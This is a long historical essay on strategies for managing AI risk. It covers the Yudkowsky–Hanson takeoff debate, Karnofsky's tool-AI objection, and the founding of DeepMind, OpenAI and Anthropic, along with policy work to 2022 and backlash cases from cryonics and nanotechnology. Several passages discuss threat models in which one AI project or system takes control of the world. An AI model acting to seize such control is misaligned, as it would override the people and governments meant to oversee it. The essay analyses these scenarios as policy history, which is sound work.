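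### Movements and money

The atomic scientists' record partly supports Yudkowsky's pessimism about movements. The scientists quickly helped stop a bill in one country, but they failed to win international control, which was closer to what a worldwide limit on AI would need.

Yudkowsky's comparison of costs is weaker. It compares the $100 million a group would spend with the global political change it would hope to achieve. A team that had raised the money would still have to solve a problem that he called extremely difficult. A fair comparison would be between the chance that $100 million of research produces a Friendly AI and the chance that $100 million of campaigning produces a useful law, but nobody in 2008 had a good estimate of either.

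His fallback also conflicts with his first premise. If a movement takes decades, people who wait to see whether AI improves suddenly or slowly will start organising too late. In his defence, researchers could make most AIs Friendly partly by copying a design that worked, which would take less persuasion than passing a law.

### Hanson's objection to a sudden takeover

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the first-mover effect in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008. MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep everything to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

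The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea, but useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

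Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over where Engelbart had not. He attributed the difference largely to how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own ability to improve. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but left their brains the same, while an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking.

Hanson returned to the subject on his blog, Overcoming Bias, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. He accepted that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people. But he thought intelligence was a name for being good at many tasks, each of which needs its own well-made software. A project would therefore have to improve thousands of parts faster than the rest of the world combined. If it kept its improvements secret, it would also lose the income from selling them. He compared the idea to someone's hearing in the year 1000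 that "industry" was coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it alone and waving it about in the town square.

Hanson complained that Bostrom had assumed a sudden takeoff without arguing for it. This was a little unfair, since Bostrom had a chapter on the speed of takeoff, which defined an AI's rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. But that formula mainly explains why an AI might improve quickly, and Hanson wanted to know why everyone else would fall so far behind. Econlib (2013) had already published a comment that agreed with Hanson about gradual, decentralised change but expressed surprise that he found superintelligence plausible at all.

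If Hanson was right, keeping a small project secret was a poor plan. He had suggested that people who feared domination by one competitor should encourage measures that narrow the gap between the best and the rest, such as leaks, shared standards and companies owning large stakes in one another. Those measures would help if the danger was one dominant AI, but if any single AI could cause a catastrophe, they would make things worse by spreading the ability to build one.

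So far, the leading AI companies have stayed fairly close to one another, as Hanson would have expected. But Yudkowsky's argument was about AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and companies have only recently begun to give their models much of that work.

### Karnofsky's objections to the Institute

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donating to the Institute. He thought an AI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous even if its designers had a proof that it was safe. In the passage discussed in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he gives several reasons. The designers might fail to express their values correctly in the program, or the values might lead to disaster even if expressed correctly. The AI might also have a mistaken model of the world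 that caused no trouble until the AI had substantially changed its surroundings.

Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. A map program works out the best route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought developers could build very capable AI that worked the same way, and that the Institute had neglected this possibility. Yudkowsky replied that a program planning something complicated still needs a standard for ranking plans, and that people cannot safely approve a plan whose consequences they do not understand. Companies later sold AI mostly as a tool that answered questions, but soon found customers for versions that acted without a person approving each step.

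Karnofsky also doubted that this organisation could do the work, because it had few impressive endorsements, little to show for its efforts and few ways of finding out when it was wrong. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, accepted much of the criticism and said that improvements were under way. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had already written in 2010 that the Institute was too small to do all the necessary research itself. By then it was mostly publishing papers and running conferences and a programme for visiting researchers, hoping that others would join in.

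Karnofsky's argument counts against the plan even if Hanson is wrong. If the first powerful AI determines the future, a group that is likely to make a mistake should not try to build it. The Institute's best answer was that someone less careful would build it anyway, but that is a better reason to study safety than to try to build it first. MIRI never built such an AI, and by 2024 it had turned to public campaigning.

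### Who gave them the right?

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that the Institute's neglect of politics was a fundamental error. He quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky had also thought regulation unnecessary, because he expected the most advanced projects to have the researchers best able to make AI Friendly.

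In the email exchange that followed, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a good outcome, and said that no supporter of regulation had yet done so. Hibbard replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that he did not have all the answers about how to regulate, but that unsafe AI was very likely without regulation. He could not say what inspectors would look for, which is the early half of the Collingridge dilemma. Yudkowsky's plan was also incomplete, because he did not yet have a way to build a Friendly AI.

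Three years later, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked more sharply whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government? His questions showed the political side of the first-mover effect. An AI that can stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI has more power than any government, and a local strategy would create one without anyone voting on it.

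Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what people would want was partly an answer to this, since the AI would serve humanity's wishes rather than its programmers'. But the programmers would still decide how to extrapolate, whose wishes to count and when to switch the machine on. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard complained that the newer theory still discounted the politics that would come before the AI. On the question of whose wishes to count, one commenter in a 2013 online discussion expected a much better result from an AI that extrapolated only his own wishes and those of a few friends and some trusted authorities. Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics and AI, replied that everyone else would prefer an AI based on their own friends too.

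### Government support and international cooperation

Some writers wanted governments involved without a mass movement. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, proposed that the United States pay for civilian research into friendly AI, to give researchers in the most technologically advanced country a reason to work on it. If they succeeded, the AI could also help officials spot the dangers of other technologies early. He thought bans and heavy regulation would fail because AI gives armies an advantage, so countries that obeyed would lose power to those that did not. Even within one country, the authorities would find it very hard to stop individuals from doing research.

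This was a local strategy backed by a state's resources, and it needed only a willing funding agency. McGinnis was less worried about AI than the Institute was. He thought people feared it because they wrongly expected it to share human malevolence. Yudkowsky and his colleagues agreed that malice was unlikely, but feared an indifferent machine that took the energy and materials people need to live. They also rejected a restrictive treaty because, much as McGinnis argued, the benefits of AI and the advantage it gave over competitors would make such a treaty hard to enforce.

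Tomasik thought governments would probably get involved even if nobody asked them to. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (2013), he predicted that the US military would confiscate a private project that came close to success, unless the military missed the signs or the developers hid well or moved abroad. Countries racing each other would then skimp on safety. He suggested working on stronger international institutions, better ways to check compliance, and trade, which has tended to make war less likely. He still guessed that a donation to research like MIRI's would do more good, and recommended work on cooperation mainly to people who did not want to fund MIRI.

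He was also unsure whether to discuss the subject in public, because a friend had warned him that talk of an AI arms race might make governments start one sooner. He consulted two people privately before he posted. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the risks. They thought not, because a foreign power would then probably build it first. Their answer gives some support to the friend's worry, since they had heard a warning about AI and concluded that America should not fall behind. But this was one conversation with a military audience, and one commenter pointed out that governments might not notice AI until it was too late.

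*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, collected the proposals of the period. MIRI issued it in 2013, and a journal published it in 2015. The proposals included measures for society, ways to confine or police an AI from outside, and ways to give an AI goals that would not lead it to do harm. The measures for society ranged from doing nothing, through regulating research, to giving up the technology. Few of the proposals came with a plan for winning over voters or legislators.

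### Bostrom on timing and collaboration

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* kept Yudkowsky's main premise but put more weight on cooperation. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades. In that case, he thought, a single project would probably gain enough of a lead to control the world unless there was extensive collaboration beforehand.

He still wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, so that people would not have to survive the dangers of both in turn. But he did not conclude that people should hurry. They needed time to learn how to control a superintelligence, and he thought faster progress in computer hardware would probably make the outcome worse by leaving them less time to do so.

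Collaboration would reduce the pressure to rush, let projects share what they learned about safety, and make fighting over the result less likely. Bostrom suggested that developers could start early and informally by accepting the principle that superintelligence should be built only for the benefit of all humanity, and that companies could promise to share any enormous profits. This partly answered Hibbard, because a project that made such promises would at least owe something to the people it had not consulted. But these were only promises, and a developer who expected to win the race would have the strongest reason to break them.

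### The price of building first

Rising costs undermined the premise that a small group could raise enough money. In 2010 the Institute described AI as mainly a software problem that needed new insight rather than more hardware. If that had been right, a dozen brilliant people with $100 million might have been enough. Instead, the most capable systems came from training neural networks (programs that learn from examples) on more and more chips. Yudkowsky had called neural networks opaque in his 2008 chapter. He had also feared that researchers would develop powerful, mature methods that nobody could use to build a Friendly AI without redoing decades of work.

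Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. Yudkowsky's $100 million would be worth roughly $150 million today, so training Grok 4 cost more than three times his whole budget, not counting salaries and most of the failed experiments. A charity could still pay for safety research, but only a very large company, a state or a firm with rich investors could hope to build the technology first.

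The expense also weakened one argument against regulation. James Miller, an economist who joined Tomasik's discussion, had imagined an American president who could not monitor a Chinese AI programme because it consisted of only twenty software engineers. Today's data centres are much harder to hide. Governments will still find it hard to stop others from acquiring older AI abilities, because matching an existing model gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve.

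## AI companies and quiet policy work, 2010 to 2022: seeking influence from inside

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist and former game designer, spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran each year. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* says he had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly to get a minute with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the event. Yudkowsky introduced them, according to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's study of the field's donors and organisations. Hassabis raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. In November he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

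The Institute had hoped to build a safe AI with donations. DeepMind also began with a small team that wanted to build one first, but it could sell shares to pay for computers and salaries, and its investors would eventually want something in return.

### DeepMind and the terms of its sale

DeepMind's founders knew the arguments that AI could be dangerous. According to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, Legg called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview. Hassabis hoped to manage the risk by bringing the best researchers together in one team so that nobody would have to race, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him.

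Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. Hassabis had cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games, so he did not need the sale to keep the company going, but Google could give him far more money and computing power. According to one of Hodson's anonymous sources, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, if the company ever created any, under the control of an Ethics Board. Another source told Hodson that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board.

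Bostrom told The Guardian that he could not think of another small company that had obtained such a mechanism from a large buyer. But neither company published the names of the board's members, and DeepMind declined to answer the newspaper's questions about the board. The agreement partly addressed Hibbard's question about who would control a private group's superintelligence, but people outside the two companies could not check it.

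The agreement also covered a technology that did not exist yet, while Google funded DeepMind from the start. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017. In 2018 Google took over its health division, for which Suleyman had set up a separate panel of independent reviewers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. In 2026, when Google agreed to let the US military use its models, the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* called this the kind of outcome the terms of the sale should have prevented.

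### Altman's letter and his laboratory

Sam Altman began by proposing regulation. In early 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few days later, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he called on all governments to regulate its development. He thanked Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and especially Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, for reading drafts.

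Altman wanted a new American agency to watch for groups making progress and have companies periodically show it what their systems could do. Past a certain point, it might require developers to work on computers with no outside connection and to approve each step of a program's self-improvement. He expected these rules to prevent accidents at best. He thought companies would comply because most large investors do not want to break major laws, so companies that broke the rules would struggle to raise money, as online gambling companies had. He did not think a little regulation would make American companies lose their lead.

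On 25 May Altman emailed Elon Musk, who had already tried to buy DeepMind. He wrote that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*).

A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory of seven to ten people, with five governors who would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world". He also mentioned a letter on regulation, which he proposed to release once the laboratory was going, as something the work had made him think about (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). Musk replied, "Agree on all."

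Altman still wanted regulation, and he expected more people to support the letter once the laboratory existed. He was building it partly to gain influence over the rules. But once it opened, he would no longer be an outsider asking governments to restrain AI developers, as he had been in March, because his own organisation would be one of them.

Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, most of which never arrived. The month before, Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI later published. Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in an email quoted in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* that he hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning instead of any one company.

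Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and heard its plans before they backed OpenAI. According to the passage from Mallaby quoted in *Book review*, Hassabis thought Musk had double-crossed him. Hassabis's plan for a single team required unanimous cooperation, in Yudkowsky's sense, because one well-funded defector could defeat it. Musk defected even though he shared Hassabis's fears.

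### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI argued there that to deal with AGI's effects on society, it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

The charter also promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would be the judge of its competitor's values and prospects, at the moment when it had the most to lose by stopping. The company's new principles of April 2026 omitted the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since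 the 2018 version*.

OpenAI's founders soon found that they needed much more money than a charity could raise. In 2019 they created a company under the non-profit and capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI had acknowledged in its charter that it would need substantial resources and promised to keep conflicts of interest small.

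### Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier

In late 2020 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they started Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their reasons. They thought that AI might match people at most intellectual work within about a decade, that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and that researchers needed to study safety on the most capable models.

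Anthropic planned for three possibilities. If safety proved easy, it would mostly help spread the benefits of AI and advise on policy. If safety was hard but solvable, it would look for methods that other developers could copy. If safety was impossible, it would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that governments and others could stop dangerous AI from being built. Anthropic, which was built on a local strategy, would then be calling for a majoritarian or even a unanimous one.

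Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company also generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable.

### The argument for influence from the frontier

The companies' reasons combine into an argument with four steps:

1. Somebody will build the technology anyway.
2. Safety research needs the most capable models.
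3. A leading company can set norms for the others and help governments write good laws.
4. It is therefore better for a cautious developer to lead than a careless one.

Even if somebody will build AGI anyway, each new company may bring the date closer. Suppose three careless companies are trying to build it, and each has a steady chance of success that would take it twenty years on average if it worked alone. The first success will come after about 6.7 years on average. If a careful company with the same chance joins, the average falls to 5 years, and the careful company has a one-in-four chance of being first.

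Suppose also that AGI leads to catastrophe 20% of the time if a careless company builds it, and 10% of the time if the careful one does. By joining, the careful company lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%, but it also removes 20 months in which people could have worked on safety. If that work would have lowered the careless companies' risk to 17%, the careful company should have stayed out. These numbers are invented, and a new company that hires its rivals' staff may slow them down. But whether joining raises or lowers the risk depends on small differences that nobody could measure.

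Defenders of the new companies reply that others would have taken their place. Campos and Schiff describe a dispute over $30 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, granted to OpenAI in 2017. Critics thought the money sped up AI. Supporters replied that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave the foundation some say over safety.

That reply is more convincing about money than about unusual people. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which showed how predictably AI improves with more computing power and data, and their team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Others might soon have noticed the same pattern, but their work gave investors an early reason to believe that spending more would improve AI. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up dangerous technology, and cited its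 restraint in publishing research and releasing models as part of its answer.

Anthropic argued that safety research needs the most capable models, because the worst problems might appear only in systems near human ability and some safety methods do not work on small models. It also argued that access to another company's model over the internet would not be enough, because researchers need to examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) likewise reported that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

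Yet some important methods began on small models. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips was better. A second program learned to predict the person's choices, and the robot practised whatever that program rated highly. Developers later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models more helpful and less offensive. Anthropic's own early successes in working out what happens inside language models also came from small models.

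The claim is true of some safety research, and probably of a growing share as models improve. It doesn't follow that the researchers must own a company that sells the models. A government could have paid for a public laboratory or required companies to admit outside researchers, although in 2021 no government was offering either on that scale.

A model that follows instructions is safer in some ways and much easier to sell. Anthropic defended human feedback as real safety research, partly because developers might invest more in safety if it also improved their products. For people who feared a race, this commercial benefit was a reason for concern.

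*A leading company can set norms and inform law.* OpenAI tried this in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released the model in stages and published the full version in November, after two graduate students had made their own copy. In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published shared guidelines for releasing language models, but competitors did not have to adopt them.

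The companies had more success in getting officials to listen. In April 2018 OpenAI's Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to a House subcommittee. Clark (2018) presented policy advice, safety research and demonstrations of powerful systems as parts of the same work. One of these systems played the computer game Dota 2, and a company that had just built such a system could explain it better than almost anyone else.

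Officials who depend on a company for facts may hear mainly the facts that suit it. The physicists who taught Congress about the bomb in 1945 had no commercial stake in it, and they were asking for limits on their own government. An AI company can sincerely want safety rules and still prefer rules that it can afford to follow but new competitors cannot. Independent experts can correct for this only if they know enough about the systems, and by 2022 most people who did worked for the companies.

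*A cautious leader is better than a careless one.* To stay in the lead, a company must raise money and sell products, and its investors and customers may want it to be less cautious. Campos and Schiff report that many in the field thought OpenAI and Anthropic were far more concerned about risk than a company like Meta, while others blamed those two for speeding up AI the most.

OpenAI pointed to its charter and its cap on returns, which would reduce its incentive to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. In 2023 Anthropic promised to let an outside organisation test its models and to commit publicly to safety standards that it would have to meet before developing models beyond a certain level of ability. It has since called its whole position a calculated bet.

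These safeguards were better than nothing, but the companies could rewrite most of them. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. Anthropic's plan to sound the alarm has a further difficulty, which the company partly recognised when it wrote that the worst case might look like the best one until someone builds a very powerful system. By then Anthropic would have investors and customers, and it would have to tell them that nobody could make its product safe.

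### Expert policy work without mass outreach

Other people sought influence by advising governments. In 2016 Karnofsky began a programme on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, which had given $330 million to the field by 2023. The money paid for technical research, training and conferences as well as policy work. Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board when Open Philanthropy made its grant, so some of the same people sought influence through both AI companies and governments.

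In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. CSET's analysts studied subjects that officials already cared about, such as China's AI industry and the supply of advanced computer chips, so officials could use their work without holding any view about superintelligence.

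Fellowships placed people inside government. TechCongress had been placing technologists in congressional offices since 2016. In 2021 Open Philanthropy announced its own technology fellowship, which paid people to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for a year or two. Congressional offices have small budgets, and Congress had closed its own technology advisory office in 1995, so many offices welcomed a free expert. Fellows learned how laws are made and were there to advise if their subject suddenly became urgent, as Condon had been for Senator McMahon in 1945. After 2022 journalists criticised such fellowships for giving donors influence over policy.

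Funders gave several reasons for keeping this work quiet, including that they did not know what to ask for. Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, wrote in December 2020 that it was hard to identify goals that, if achieved, would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. This was the early half of the Collingridge dilemma again. It made sense to train advisers before launching a campaign, though this uncertainty would have been a poor reason to put one off forever.

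Another concern was that warnings might encourage people to build AI. Karnofsky explained in early 2023 that people who hear that AI is dangerous may remember mostly that it is powerful, and hurry to get it first. As a reader commenting on the email archives points out, both Altman and Musk had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they founded OpenAI. But the book was not a mass campaign, and the people it prompted to build AI were rich and well connected, while an ordinary voter who read it could not have opened a laboratory. The example therefore counts at least as much against quiet persuasion in Silicon Valley as against speaking to the public.

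Organisers also wanted researchers to speak freely. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from technology, kept journalists out of its first large AI conference, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. AI researchers who disliked headlines about killer robots could therefore attend without seeming to endorse them. Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research soon after the conference.

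Campos and Schiff think habit mattered too. The field had presented AI risk as a technical problem from the beginning, which gave ordinary people little to do. It formed close ties with AI companies but largely failed to ally with researchers working on bias, privacy and other present harms, who had their own quarrels with the companies and would have been more natural partners. Some of these researchers thought talk of extinction distracted from the people AI was already hurting, while some in AI safety thought present harms were tiny by comparison with extinction.

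Campos and Schiff contrast this with Henry Spira, an American animal-welfare campaigner who had little money. He talked regularly with employees of companies such as Revlon, but he also threatened the companies with hostile advertisements and demonstrations until they made specific changes. The AI policy experts had similar conversations but no threat to back them up. They could persuade an official or executive who was already inclined to agree, but they had no way to pressure one who wasn't. Close friendships with company staff also made it harder for funders to pay for anything the companies would see as an attack.

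### The position in late 2022

No country had a binding law that required a frontier developer to test its models for catastrophic dangers or hold back a model that failed. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in April 2021, but governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating it. The proposal mainly regulated particular uses, such as software for hiring people, and barely covered general-purpose models. In October 2022 the White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which had no legal force. China was regulating recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, largely to control what people saw online.

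The most forceful American measure came on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSET's analysts had described for years how heavily China depended on a few foreign suppliers of that equipment, and some of those analysts had since joined the Biden administration. Their research probably helped officials design the rules. But the administration's stated aim was to hold back China's military, which it had reasons to do without advice from people worried about AI safety. The rules also did not limit what American developers could build.

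The policy experts could more confidently cite people and relationships as results of their work. Matheny joined the White House in 2021 and became head of RAND, one of the largest American policy institutes, in 2022. The British government wrote in its 2021 AI strategy that it took seriously the long-term risk of AGI with the wrong goals. A few dozen people in Washington and London now understood both the technology and how government works, so officials who became worried about AI would know whom to consult.

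By 2022, the companies had hired many of the world's safety researchers, given them the newest models to study, and used their methods in commercial products. The founders of three leading developers had publicly treated AI as a possible threat to humanity, which no other dangerous industry could match. But the companies had not prevented a race among themselves, and no outside body could make any of them stop.

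Both routes also depended on a few rich people. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested about $500 million in Anthropic, and his foundation promised more than $100 million in grants, many of them for work on AI risk. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some of the organisations the foundation supported lost their funding within days. Prosecutors soon charged Bankman-Fried with fraud.

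On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which passed a million users within a week. Anthropic had kept Claude private since the spring, but in March 2023 it started offering the model to customers, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

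## Whether early advocacy provokes opposition: cryonics, nanotechnology and studies of protest

Before 2022, the people who advised governments about AI mostly avoided public campaigns, partly because they feared that early organising would provoke opposition from people who would otherwise have stayed out of the argument. This can happen in at least four ways, which involve different opponents.

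### Four kinds of backlash

Experts in a neighbouring field may turn against campaigners to protect their own reputation. Cryobiologists, who study living tissue at low temperatures, seem to have turned against advocates of cryonics for this reason. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

Companies may organise against a movement that threatens their profits. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million, in August 2025. Street protest is very unlikely to have provoked them, since a London demonstration that summer by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, drew only a few dozen people. State legislators were by then passing bills to regulate AI companies, which gave the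 industry a much stronger reason to organise.

An issue may become associated with one political party, so that the other party's supporters reject it. American opinion on AI has recently moved in this direction. Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats, but now Democrats worry more.

Warnings may also attract builders and investors, as Karnofsky feared they would with AI. The engineer Eric Drexler's warnings and promises about nanotechnology seem to have helped inspire a large American research programme, but it funded work other than the technology that people feared.

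### Muehlhauser's study of young fields

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines how other young fields grew. Luke Muehlhauser was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, then one of the largest funders of AI safety. He chose cases that resembled the small field of AI risk in mid-2016 and had useful histories. He read or skimmed more than 50 books, studying bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields quickly, and warned that his impressions of the other fields were more likely to be wrong.

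His main conclusion was that most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships and professorships, have been tried before and often work, which is encouraging for a funder. He also concluded that fields differ enormously in who pays for them and in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort instead of outside events.

Bioethics grew despite annoying doctors. From the 1960s, philosophers and theologians began to work full-time on questions that American doctors had neglected, such as how to treat research subjects. Many doctors thought their medical training was enough to answer them. But none of the American medical schools in a large 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, and courts and government commissions wanted advice. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser estimated that funders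 had spent only $10 million to $20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s.

European medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, and the newcomers remained less important there. This suggests that hostile experts are most dangerous to a new field when they already have authority over its subject. Both fields that Muehlhauser classed as failures faced such experts.

### Cryonics

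Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, made the case for cryonics in a popular book in 1964, and enthusiasts froze the first person in 1967. Half a century later, companies had frozen only about 250 people.

The early advocates of cryonics sought attention in the popular media before they had done much science, and were dismissive of cryobiologists. Many cryobiologists resented seeing an idea with no compelling evidence get more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the attention had brought in a lot of money.

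According to a history that Muehlhauser used, the cryobiologists then organised to keep the advocates out. They repeatedly called them frauds, until the advocates threatened to sue. In professional societies, they denied promotion to colleagues with links to cryonics or asked them to resign, and changed the bylaws to stop others with such links from joining. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the advocates had to build their own. They urged California's regulator of funeral directors to investigate the advocates and shut them down.

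Mike Darwin, who wrote the history, was a cryonicist, and Muehlhauser cautions that he may have been biased. The cryobiologists also had a reason for hostility that had little to do with publicity. In 1979 relatives learned that a Californian cryonics society had let the bodies in its vault thaw. Three years later, the Society for Cryobiology barred people who froze the dead.

### Molecular nanotechnology

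Drexler wanted to build machines, much smaller than a living cell, that would join atoms in exact patterns. He described a route to them in a scientific paper in 1981, but he became famous through a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). He co-founded the Foresight Institute the same year to prepare people for the technology.

The book promised cheap goods and extraordinary medicine, but it also warned about machines that could copy themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, a single machine would become about 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler worried that such machines might consume the living world, an accident that people came to call "grey goo". He published a detailed technical book in 1992, but far fewer people read it.

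President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, in January 2000. That April, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, cited grey goo in a magazine essay that proposed giving up some kinds of research. Researchers seeking federal money for new materials then had to answer questions about whether nanotechnology could end the world.

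Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, attacked Drexler's idea in 2001. He argued that a machine could not place atoms one at a time, because the "fingers" holding them would be too fat to fit into the space where a chemical reaction happens, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes do in cells. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which limits what they can make.

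*Chemical and Engineering News*, the American chemists' magazine, printed the exchange between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. Smalley, who became the best-known critic of *Engines of Creation*, wrote that the book had started his interest in nanotechnology. He also accused Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

Two days later President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The House of Representatives had wanted a study of whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was feasible, but the final law called for one on "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already studied. The law expanded a programme that Clinton had started, although Muehlhauser dates the whole programme to 2003. He notes that the programme's organisers largely excluded Drexler.

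Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014) records the view of a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who followed the field but said he was not an expert on its history. Marblestone thought that Drexler's vision initially inspired the programme, but that alarm about grey goo pushed it towards small projects such as new nanoparticles. He said that many scientists avoided molecular manufacturing because speculation and alarm could have damaged their careers. He also pointed out that nobody had the basic tools to pursue it in 2003.

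The public had been hearing about grey goo for eighteen years when, in 2004, Drexler and a co-author explained that a tiny factory would not need machines that could copy themselves and roam freely.

### Did publicity do the damage?

Muehlhauser suspected that early publicity and contempt for neighbouring scientists had slowed both fields. He also admitted that their questionable feasibility might explain everything.

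For cryonics, weak evidence was probably the larger problem. Nobody has revived a frozen person, so even a polite movement would have had few results to show a funding agency. Better relations might have gained the advocates a few collaborators and spared them building their own vessels.

The case of nanotechnology is harder to judge. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how well Drexler's proposed machines would perform, and it recommended experiments. There was a reasonable case for spending a little money on them, and Drexler's reputation probably made that money harder to get. But related research continued. Marblestone says that work on structures built from DNA developed almost at random, through piecemeal work by scattered researchers, and he attributes this to the short-term incentives of scientists and governments. Drexler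 had proposed designing new proteins in 1981 as a first step towards these machines, and David Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for designing them. The publicity seems to have hurt Drexler and his name for the field more than the research.

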